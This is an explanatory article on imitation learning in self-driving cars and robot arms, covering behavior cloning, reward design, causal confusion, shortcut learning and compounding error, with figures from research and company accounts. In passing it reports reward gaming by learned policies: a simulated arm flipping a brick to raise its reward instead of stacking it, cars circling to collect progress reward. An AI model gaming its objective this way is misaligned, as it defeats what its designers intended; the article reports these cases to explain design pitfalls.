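# Imitation learning in self-driving cars and robotic manipulation: why failures surface in service and how to catch them earlier

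## What is imitation learning, and where do cars and robots use it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers have used it to steer vehicles since the 1980s, and in the 2020s it became a common way to train robot arms and hands. A person drives or works while the machine records its sensor readings and the person's actions, and a neural network then learns to produce similar actions from similar readings. Engineers therefore do not have to specify what good driving or careful handling consists of. However, the system is not guaranteed to work in situations that the recordings leave out, and developers have sometimes encountered those situations only after their product was in service.

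The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. For a car keeping its lane on a motorway, it includes the car's position in the lane, the curve of the road, the grip of the tyres and what the driver alongside is about to do. For a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, it includes where the cup stands, how full it is and how slippery it is. No machine has access to the whole state. It has only an observation, which consists of camera images and a speed reading in the car, or camera images and joint angles in the arm. An action is the command that follows, such as a steering angle, or a small movement of the gripper together with "open" or "close". The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions.

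A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task, with observations paired with actions. Collecting one in a car is easy, since the person just drives. For a robot arm, the usual method is teleoperation, in which a person moves a controller or a second arm and the robot follows.

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as a large pile of separate examples, each pairing an observation o with the expert's action a, and adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to

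maximize (1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), summed over the examples i = 1 to N.

Here π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action the expert took. If the driver steered two degrees left and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, the example contributes log 0.5, or about −0.7. A probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so training adjusts the policy most on examples where it gave the expert's action a low probability. When the action is a single number and the network outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, the objective amounts to minimizing the average squared difference between the guess and the expert's action. The formula has no term for a collision or a broken cup, and it averages only over observations that the expert's behavior produced.

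Reinforcement learning uses a reward function in place of the expert's recorded actions. A reward function is a formula that scores behavior, for instance by giving one point for every metre the car travels inside its lane. The policy acts, often in a simulator, and training shifts it towards actions that raise its total score over time.

Wayve, a British self-driving company, has tried both reinforcement learning and imitation learning on roughly the same problem. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* (2018) describes a Wayve car that learned lane following by reinforcement, with feedback from a safety driver who took the wheel when necessary. Wayve (2019) described a car that copied human driving and also took route instructions. This variant, called conditional imitation learning, deals with an ambiguity at junctions, where the correct response to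 the same camera image can be a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the passenger wants to go.

### Open loop and closed loop

A developer with an hour of recorded motorway driving can easily test a lane-keeping policy by feeding it each frame and comparing its steering with the driver's. This is called an open-loop test. If the policy steers half a degree too far right at one frame, the test records an error of half a degree, but the next frame still shows the car where the human driver had it, in the middle of the lane.

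In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, whether in a simulator or on a real road. At 20 metres per second, a car whose heading is off by half a degree drifts sideways about 17 centimetres each second. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it reaches the lane line in under five seconds unless the policy corrects the heading. The policy must do so using off-centre views that a competent driver seldom records.

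Other road users are part of the loop too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens the replay of recorded data to "stepping into a video replay" because the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop simulation, a driver who cuts across the lanes responds when the car brakes or swerves. Recordings of a robot reaching for a cup have the same limitation as recorded traffic. The gripper always arrives at the handle, whatever the policy would have done, and the cup stays put even if the policy would have nudged it aside.

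Behavior cloning is open-loop training, because the network's output on one example doesn't change the next. When the policy runs, its outputs do affect what it sees next. In *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Chitta, Packer and colleagues call this difference between training and use a fundamental gap. One result is compounding error, in which small mistakes grow as each one carries the policy further from its training data.

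### Types of policy

Engineers traditionally built driving software as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end network instead learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a driving plan, and its training signal comes from the final driving task. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. In its narrow sense, it means a network that turns camera pixels directly into steering. Many current systems are also called end-to-end because their developers train the parts together around the final plan, although the systems keep internal maps, lists of detected objects and safety filters. The term therefore describes how the parts connect, but doesn't specify whether the network learned from human driving, a reward or both.

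Diffusion policies, which are common in manipulation, address a weakness of cloning with squared error. If half the demonstrators reach around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error goes straight into the obstacle. To train a diffusion policy, engineers add random noise to the expert's recorded actions, and the network learns to remove the noise, given the observation. In use, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps to produce a usable motion. Different starting noise can lead to the left or right path, so the policy does not have to average them. The noise-removal error replaces the log-probability in the formula above, which the network does not compute directly.

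Action chunking means predicting a short sequence of actions and executing it before looking again. A robot that takes 50 commands a second might predict 50 at once, a full second of motion. The movement tends to be smoother, and there are fewer decisions at which to go wrong, but if the cup slips early in the chunk the arm carries on regardless until the next look. (Control engineers call this open-loop execution, which is a different thing from an open-loop test.)

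A vision-language-action model takes images and text, such as "put the cup on the top shelf", and outputs actions. Developers typically start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on demonstrations. The types overlap, because a vision-language-action model may well generate its actions in chunks, by diffusion. Larger models are slower. Waymo found vision-language models too slow for real-time control of a car, and uses one to give hints about unusual scenes while a faster network handles immediate reactions.

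### From ALVINN to the present

The first well-known example is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 to map images of the road to steering commands. Guan and colleagues trace the development from ALVINN to PilotNet, NVIDIA's 2016 system, which did the same with a much larger network on real roads. Conditional imitation came next, followed by attempts to fix cloning's weaknesses. Waymo's ChauffeurNet added synthetic disturbances to recorded drives so that the training data contained recoveries. *Learning by Cheating* trained a teacher with access to the exact state of the simulated world, then trained a camera-only student to copy it. Since about 2023, the emphasis has moved to networks that learn perception, prediction and planning together, and more recently to language models that drive. Robotic manipulation adopted learning later.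 *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes hand-written methods lasting into the 2010s, then deep learning, then wide use of both imitation and reinforcement learning, and now the addition of large language and vision-language models.

### Who is responsible when the policy is wrong

An operational design domain is the set of conditions a developer designs a system to handle, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. For the lane-keeping car, it might be divided motorways in dry weather. A warehouse or kitchen robot also has one in practice, even if nobody has written it down. It might include particular shelves and lighting, and rigid cups but not wine glasses.

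Within that domain, the division of work between human and machine can vary. A supervised driver-assistance system, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, steers and brakes while a person watches the road and stands ready to take over. A driverless system, Level 4, does all the driving inside its domain and must be able to reach a safe stop without help. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, stresses that the level describes who is responsible, not how capable the technology is, which is a fair reading of the standard. Tesla credits its reported collision rates to the driver, the driver monitoring and the software together, so those rates don't show how the network would perform alone. A person supervising a Level 2 system may correct a copying error by taking the wheel, while the same error in a driverless car may cause a crash.

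### Which driving systems rely on imitation

Chitta and colleagues say behavior cloning is the dominant way to train driving policies, though they also find gaps between published research and industry practice. Company accounts broadly support the claim that behavior cloning is dominant, but they also show that companies often combine it with other methods.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the clearest example of a large consumer system built on imitation. Tesla writes that the network at its core learns behaviors that "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and says the feature has been used for over 6.5 billion miles. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI work, argued that training on human data also teaches value judgments, such as whether to steer around a puddle by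 briefly entering an empty oncoming lane.

Imitation is only part of the training. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage", which implies that the stage already existed. The upgrade added rewards for proactive safety around small animals. The notes do not give the reward function or say how much of the final behavior comes from reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 to early-access users and claimed a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but it did not give the baseline figure, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

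Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a hybrid system. It reports in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on high-quality manual driving data but now has far more driverless mileage. The driving model also practises in simulation, where it is trained by reinforcement learning. When an automated critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates a better alternative and adds it to the training data. This closely resembles imitation of a corrected, machine-made demonstration, although Waymo does not specify the training objective. Waymo also trains smaller models that fit in the car to reproduce the behavior of large "teacher" models. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Attributing a Waymo failure to imitation would require knowing which of these parts caused it, and that information is rarely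 public.

After an early experiment with reinforcement learning, Wayve switched to training its model to imitate human drivers. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that employees collected less than 40 hours of driving around Cambridge before the model could drive round the block. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with chief executive Alex Kendall, describes the current product as an end-to-end system for carmakers, including Nissan. According to the software firm ZenML's summary of a Wayve talk, the model learns rules such as stopping at red lights by imitating drivers. It is less clear how much closed-loop training the current model receives. IoT Insider reported that Wayve began offering rides in London through Uber in September 2026, with a licensed driver still supervising.

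NVIDIA supplies chips and driving software to other companies. Its Hydra-MDP planner learns to imitate both human drivers and rule-based planners because, according to NVIDIA, methods that mainly imitate human trajectories often lack sensitivity to safety.

### Which robots rely on imitation

Research on multi-fingered robot hands has shifted from training in simulation toward learning from human demonstrations. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers that train or test a policy for such hands. Of these, 54 used reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, where the policy has access to facts a real robot cannot sense. In 2023, 13 papers trained in simulation and 4 from human demonstrations; in 2024, the counts were 15 and 18. Demonstrations accounted for 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 and 8 of the first 13 from 2026. Abuelsamen describes the change as replacing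 the problem of designing a reward with that of collecting data. These counts cover only research papers on multi-fingered hands. Most robot arms that put cups on shelves have a simple two-jaw gripper, which Song and colleagues consider well suited to large-scale imitation because it has so few movements to control.

The best-known developers of general-purpose robot models have also relied on demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, trained its π0 model on teleoperated tasks across several types of robot. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics in 2025 from its Gemini language model and thousands of hours of teleoperation. The Toyota Research Institute's "large behavior models" are diffusion policies that learn many tasks from demonstrations at once. In February 2025, Figure, which makes humanoid robots, introduced Helix, a model trained on about 500 hours of teleoperated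 behavior.

The mix of training methods is changing in robotics too. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described a successor, π*0.6, that adds reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts and from human corrections. Figure trained its robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, while the arms and hands learned from people, so when the same humanoid drops a cup and stumbles, the two failures can come from different training methods. These accounts describe particular models at particular dates, and a robot at a customer's site may run different software.

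## Why copy people instead of writing a reward, and what does copying leave out?

Most good drivers could not write down a formula for driving well. Reinforcement learning needs such a formula as its reward, whereas imitation needs only recordings of people who already trade speed against comfort and caution, usually without thinking about it. Recordings are also a safe source of experience. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a cloned policy can learn offline from fleets of human-driven cars, whereas reinforcement learning typically takes millions of trial-and-error runs on the road or in a faithful simulator.

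### Why a driving reward is hard to write

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that matter on a drive, including progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and combine the measurements into one number. Even progress is hard to score. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although most passengers would much rather have the cancellations. Legal penalties are hard to combine because they come as fines, lost time and occasionally prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another.

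People also disagree about the weights. A passenger in a hurry, a cyclist, the manufacturer and the residents of a street want different things from the same car, and driving customs vary by region. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, though they knew of no self-driving research that had used it as the objective. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

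Much of the value of a drive comes only at the end, when the passenger reaches the destination. A 20-minute trip at ten commands a second involves 12,000 commands, and a single reward on arrival does little to show which ones helped. Designers therefore tend to add smaller rewards along the way for behavior that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Researchers call this reward shaping. Some forms provably leave the best policy unchanged, but careless shaping can change it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over for an unpredictable pedestrian.

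Knox and colleagues turned these concerns into eight sanity checks. Failing any of four checks means the reward has a fault: unsafe shaping, a ranking of two drives that people would reverse, too much tolerance of risk, or a loophole that a policy can learn. The other four checks look for warning signs: a missing attribute, an attribute counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

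They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. For ten of the papers, they reconstructed the reward in detail, mostly by writing to the authors, and used it to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

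The reward in the original paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives one point per metre of progress and a small bonus for gaining speed. It subtracts two points for entering the opposite lane and 0.00002 of a point for a collision that wrecks the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes at the halfway mark scores about 501, compared with zero for a parked car.

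### How many crashes would a reward accept?

The two rewards that ranked parking above crashing still left room for a great many crashes. Knox and colleagues measured this with an indifference point, which is the success rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same expected score. If a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, the indifference point is the p that solves

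G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for the drive. One of the two rewards came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds, that the crash comes after two, and that the parked car waits out the 20-second time limit. The totals are then:

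- success: 20 steps × −0.01, plus 1, which makes 0.8
- crash: 10 steps × −0.01, minus 10, which makes −10.1
- parked: 100 steps × −0.01, which makes −1

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. At that rate the car completes roughly five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashes once every 0.11 km scores the same as one that stays parked, and any policy that crashes slightly less often scores better.

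Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could pass while crashing 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

For Isele and colleagues' reward to require 100,000 km between collisions, with everything else unchanged, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 9 million. But early in training a policy crashes often, so with a penalty that large, its best option is to stand still, which stops it from gathering experience. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. Imitation can supply the starting policy. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* likewise suggests that reinforcement learning is most useful alongside imitation, not as a replacement for it.

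*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) later found many of the same weaknesses. Most of the papers it examined add the reward terms together, which gives safety no priority over progress. The simplest collision penalties are the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. No paper in the review adjusted its reward to the driving context. One alternative it discusses is a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority and so needs no weights. Both surveys cover academic research, much of it in simulators, and companies seldom publish the rewards they use, so the 0.11 km figure should not be taken to describe any car on the road.

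### Rewards for robot arms

Putting a cup on a shelf seems easier to score than driving because the task has a clear end, but scoring it is harder on a real robot than in a simulator. In a simulator, a program can read the cup's exact position and award a point when it is on the shelf. A real robot has to detect success from its cameras or from sensors on the shelf, and any detection errors become part of the reward. Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts, and after each one somebody has to put the cup back, or clean up if it broke, unless the robot can reset the scene itself. People who collect demonstrations also have to reset the scene, but usually for far fewer attempts, and they can see whether the cup is in the right place.

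Robots can also exploit a badly chosen reward. In 2017, DeepMind researchers trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The arm learned to flip the red brick over, which raised its underside without stacking it. A policy trained on recordings of people stacking bricks would be unlikely to do this, because nobody in the recordings would have done it.

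### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to get the benefits of a reward without asking anyone to write one. It assumes that the expert is already acting to maximize some unknown reward, and works backwards from the expert's behavior to that reward. In the classic version, an engineer lists attributes of driving, such as speed, distance to the car ahead and hard braking, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

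R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights w, finds a policy that does well under them and compares that policy's average attributes with the expert's. If the policy brakes hard five times an hour and the expert does so once, the algorithm increases the penalty on hard braking and finds a new policy. It stops when the averages roughly match. Engineers can then use the reward to train a policy in situations the recordings don't contain, which behavior cloning doesn't let them do.

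But many rewards explain the same behavior. A driver who stays two seconds behind a lorry may want room to brake, better fuel economy or less spray on the windscreen. These motives would lead to different behavior in an emergency, but they look identical on an ordinary motorway. The size of a penalty can be ambiguous too. If nobody in the recordings hits anything, a collision penalty of a thousand may reproduce them as well as one of a million, and the indifference-point calculation shows how much depends on that number.

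Knox and colleagues add that the traditional methods still require a person to choose the attributes. Neural networks can learn a reward without such a list, but there is no apparent way to check the result without already knowing the right reward. Abouelazm and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation and needs a diverse dataset. Gaps in the demonstrations can therefore lead to gaps in the learned reward.

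### What the recordings leave out

Rare events are the main thing missing from demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues describe real driving as a few simple behaviors plus a long tail of complex reactions to unusual situations, so each extra hour of recording adds a lot of lane keeping and very little else.

A made-up example shows how little a rare event affects training. Suppose 100 hours of driving are recorded at ten frames a second, giving 3.6 million examples, and a child runs into the road once, for three seconds. If the policy gives the driver's braking a probability of only 0.01 in those 30 frames, the failure lowers the average log-probability used in behavior cloning by about 0.00004. Raising the probability of the driver's action from 0.90 to 0.91 in all the other frames improves the average by 0.011, nearly 300 times as much. Engineers can give the 30 frames extra weight, but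 only if they know those frames matter.

More data doesn't necessarily help. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and got their best results in most scenarios with 10 hours. Their policies also reacted better to common car models and colours than to unusual ones. The training data came from one small town, which probably made the effect worse than it would be for a company with cars in many cities.

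Recoveries are scarce for a similar reason, since a competent driver seldom drifts towards the kerb and so seldom demonstrates how to get back. They matter because small copying errors compound once the policy drives for itself. Engineers cannot always collect the missing examples, because a learner may get into dangerous situations partway through training and, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) observe in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, it may not be possible to put a human driver into those situations to see the right response. Recoveries are easier to collect for robotic manipulation, where an operator can drop a cup on purpose and record how to pick it up.

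Demonstrations don't record which outcomes are unacceptable. A driver may leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist because anything less would be dangerous, and choose the left of two free lanes out of habit. Behavior cloning treats a departure from either choice as the same kind of error. It also penalizes a half-degree steering error equally on an empty road and beside the cyclist, which is one reason Waymo researchers have combined imitation with a simple reward.

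Human drivers also follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and cloning treats those actions as correct. Developers can filter their data, as Tesla implies when it describes imitating "high quality and safe" driving. However, a filter needs a criterion for good driving, so developers still face part of the problem of writing a reward when they select data. Codevilla and colleagues avoided bad habits by using a programmed driver that obeyed the rules, but they still found failures.

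Finally, the expert may have information that the policy cannot get. Many CARLA policies, like the student in *Learning by Cheating*, copy a programmed expert that reads the simulator's exact state. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the policy gets an example of braking for no visible reason. An expert with the exact speeds of other cars can safely pass close to them, but copying those margins is risky for a policy that has only rough speed estimates.

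In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They rewrote the expert so that it ignored objects outside the policy's camera view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and braked near visible hazards without relying on precise speeds. They then trained the same model on the same amount of data from the new expert. The model's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of 2 km routes, even though the expert drove no better. On a benchmark of 150-metre routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. A human demonstrator doesn't have a simulator's knowledge but can still see things the policy can't. For example, a teleoperator standing by the table may see the far side of a cup when the robot's camera does not.

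### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also fail because of information it has. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. They compare two policies trained on the same video, one with the dashboard visible and one with it masked. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the policy that sees it learns to brake when the light is on. This policy scores well on recorded data, but on the road the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so the light can't prompt it to start braking when a pedestrian steps out. The policy that can't see the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian, and it drives well.

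Causal confusion occurs when a policy learns to act on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. It arises easily in driving because a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking, and the earlier braking leaves traces in the current observation, such as a lit brake light or a lower speed. These traces predict the next action while the driver is in control. Once the policy takes over, they reflect its own earlier choices, including its mistakes.

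De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but played worse.

In a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, Wang and colleagues compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent positions. The policy with the record predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, it went little more than half as far, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the policy without the record did better on all three driving measures.

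Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset to rely on. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the method focuses on situations where different subsets lead to different actions and asks the expert what to do there. Alternatively, it runs the network with different subsets and keeps the one that earns the highest reward. The recordings alone don't show which subset is right, so the method needs either more help from the expert or a reward.

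### The inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues found a clear case of causal confusion in simulated city driving. They gave their policy a camera image and the car's speed. In the training data, a car that is standing still nearly always stays still the next moment, because it is waiting at a red light or behind another car. The policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle. After stopping for a red light, it sometimes failed to set off when the light turned green. The share of test drives that ended this way rose as the researchers added training data.

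They measured overall performance with a new benchmark called NoCrash, in which any significant collision ends the drive as a failure. These are the success rates of their best policy:

| Traffic | Town and weather used in training | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 97% | 90% |
| Regular traffic | 83% | 56% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 24% |

The policy drove fairly well in new scenery but badly around other road users. Inertia caused only some of the failures, and many others were collisions. The results also depended on chance. Of two copies of the model that differed only in their random initialization, one collided more and the other stopped for no reason until time ran out.

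The best policy already included a partial fix for inertia. During training it also had to predict its own speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual signs of movement and rely less on the speed reading. Without speed prediction, the success rate in the new town and weather was 66% on empty streets and 13% in dense traffic.

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, report that the speed-prediction fix leads to a high collision rate, probably because it makes the car too ready to move. They instead trained the first stage of their network to decide whether to stop or go, using labels that recorded whether the reason for stopping was a light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. This almost eliminated inertia. They also found that some cases that looked like inertia were perception errors, in which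 the network mistook part of the scene for a pedestrian or a red light.

### Do large models still learn shortcuts?

The networks in these experiments were small, and most had learned only from the task at hand. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found in *When Listening Becomes Easier* that a vision-language-action model often fails to follow a spoken instruction or to ignore an irrelevant towel, even though it starts from a model trained on a large part of the web.

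In one experiment, researchers trained models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5 went for the object that matched the camera angle, instead of the one in the instruction, in 99% and 100% of the swapped trials. With the original angles, the two models succeeded 70% and 66% of the time. Model size did not explain the difference. The much smaller SmolVLA never chose the object by camera angle, although it completed only 10% of the swapped trials.

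The researchers repeated the test with a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or right according to an instruction. In the demonstrations, the green cup always went right and the purple cup always went left, with a blue towel in the background. After training, a variant of SmolVLA succeeded in every familiar trial. When the researchers swapped the cues, it failed every trial because it placed the cup according to the cup and towel instead of the instruction. When the cup's colour was the only cue, it followed that cue in 17.5% of swapped trials. Each result comes from one trained model and 40 swapped trials, but a drop from 100% to 0% success is unlikely to be due to chance.

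Gerigk and colleagues also tested a remedy they call task scrubbing. During training, a second network learns to predict the task from the visual features alone, while the main model learns visual features that make this prediction fail. The instruction then becomes a more dependable guide to the task than the visual features. This raised π0's success in the swapped trials from 0% to 48%, and the cup-and-towel result from 0% to 100%. It was less reliable for π0.5, where one training run in three produced a model that still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time.

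The researchers built these coincidences into their data on purpose, so the failure rates don't measure how often a warehouse robot would make the same mistake. But the conditions for that mistake also occur in ordinary data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in general-purpose robot models to the way large datasets are assembled from smaller ones, each with little variety and quite different from the rest. If one laboratory records only cups and another only drawers, the look of the room is enough to identify the task.

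The evidence on memory is more mixed, and not every failure of a policy that looks at past frames is causal confusion. Researchers used to explain these failures by the copycat problem, in which the policy repeats its own previous action. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found nearly the opposite in modern diffusion policies, whose actions depended too little on what they had just done. *MOON* (2026) studied policies that navigate by following written directions and tend to carry on in the wrong direction after a mistake. Replacing the stored history with copies of the current frame or with noise left most of the harm in place, so misleading details in the old images cannot be the main cause.

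Nguyen and colleagues found a shortcut in a recent, strong driving policy. The policy receives a target point showing where the route goes next, and it learned to steer towards that point. If the point was in the next lane, the car would turn sharply towards it regardless of traffic. Better perception did not fix this. Feeding the route into the network at an earlier stage, and giving three points instead of one, raised the driving score from 34.1 to 42.1. But the car then strayed from its route more often, because steering towards the target had also brought it back whenever it drifted off.

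Driving models that give explanations in words offer another way to look for the problem. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene were affecting the car. At a junction, for example, a green light might be the reason the car is moving, while a pedestrian by the crossing would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car would not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. In the four available comparisons between a driving model and a general-purpose model built on the same language model, the driving model scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower.

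Those answers are weak evidence about the driving itself. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the car's path (r = −0.1), so a model may drive on the right cue and explain it badly, or the reverse. A fluent explanation therefore doesn't prove that the policy reacted to the right thing. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still lists shortcut learning as an open problem in end-to-end driving.

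Researchers disagree about what to call these failures. Some attribute them to distribution shift driven by the policy's own actions and see no need for a separate causal explanation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls them "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name and adds a new case, in which an operator corrects a robot's existing policy while a second network learns to predict the correction. That network receives the existing policy's action as an input and must predict the operator's action minus that same action, so the misleading cue is part of its prediction target.

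### Does a bad reward fail sooner than a bad set of demonstrations?

Copying people arguably makes failures harder to catch before service than writing a reward does. A policy in reinforcement learning acts throughout its training, so a loophole in the reward tends to show up while engineers are watching. A common example is a vehicle that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found no such blatant loopholes in the published driving papers, and suspect that the designers had noticed them and adjusted the reward. With behavior cloning, situations missing from the training recordings are usually missing from the held-out recordings too. A policy can therefore score almost perfectly on the held-out recordings without having learned how to respond when a mattress falls off the lorry in front.

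The driving rewards are a counterexample, however. Seven of the nine scored a crash above staying parked, and all of them were published. Most of the papers that used shaping judged their policies by measures other than total reward, so when a car crashed, it was hard to tell whether it had learned badly or had learned what the reward encouraged. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. This tuning removes the faults that show up in the test setting but leaves the reward's effects elsewhere unknown. A subtle loophole, such as the one that kept a simulated racing car in the middle of the track when a faster line was available, can remain because the car still drives fairly well.

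Gaps in demonstrations can also be found early. Codevilla and colleagues discovered the inertia problem in a simulator, and Gerigk and colleagues exposed the towel shortcut with a few dozen trials. Gerigk and colleagues could also estimate a model's tendency to take shortcuts without moving a robot, by checking whether its internal representation of a swapped scene was closer to the instructed task or to the misleading cue. This measure closely tracked the rate of shortcuts across 21 combinations of model and camera angle.

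These discoveries depended on tests that separated the misleading cue from the right action. Any city route with traffic lights tests for inertia this way, because a stopped car eventually has to move off. The researchers found the towel problem only because they had put the towel there and knew to move it. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since a policy trained in a simulator can reveal a bad reward only in situations the simulator contains. Either kind of fault is likely to show up before release if the policy has had to act in the situation that triggers it. Behavior cloning has the practical disadvantage that its training never requires the policy to act, so a developer has to arrange that separately.

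## Why do small copying errors grow once the policy acts by itself?

A policy can predict a person's steering accurately and still drive off the road. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple policy for a racing game that maps the screen image to a steering angle. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so it had not just memorized its examples. But it failed three or four times per lap, and more training data did not fix this. Bagnell attributes the failures to compounding error, in which one small steering mistake makes the screen look unlike most of the training images, and another mistake becomes more likely.

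### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much small copying errors can grow in the worst case. Suppose a drive consists of T steering decisions, and each step scores 1 if the car is off course and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the average probability, per step, that the policy's action differs from the expert's in situations that arise when the expert drives. An open-loop test on held-out recordings estimates ε.

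Until the policy makes its first mistake, the car is exactly where the expert would have taken it. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's states. After the mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε gives no information about how the policy behaves there. In the worst case, the car stays off course for all the remaining steps, which number T − t + 1 counting the current one. Adding up over t gives

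extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ εₜ = T²ε,

because no mistake can spoil more than T steps and the error rates εₜ add up to Tε. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be just Tε.

Take T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten commands a second, and ε = 0.001. On the expert's states, the policy makes 0.1 mistakes per drive on average. About 9.5% of drives contain a mistake. If the policy never repairs it, such a drive spends about 51 steps off course, because the mistake comes roughly halfway through on average. The average over all drives is then about 5 steps. Longer drives make the gap wider:

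| Steps in the drive (T) | Expected mistakes on the expert's states (Tε) | Expected steps off course with no repair | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

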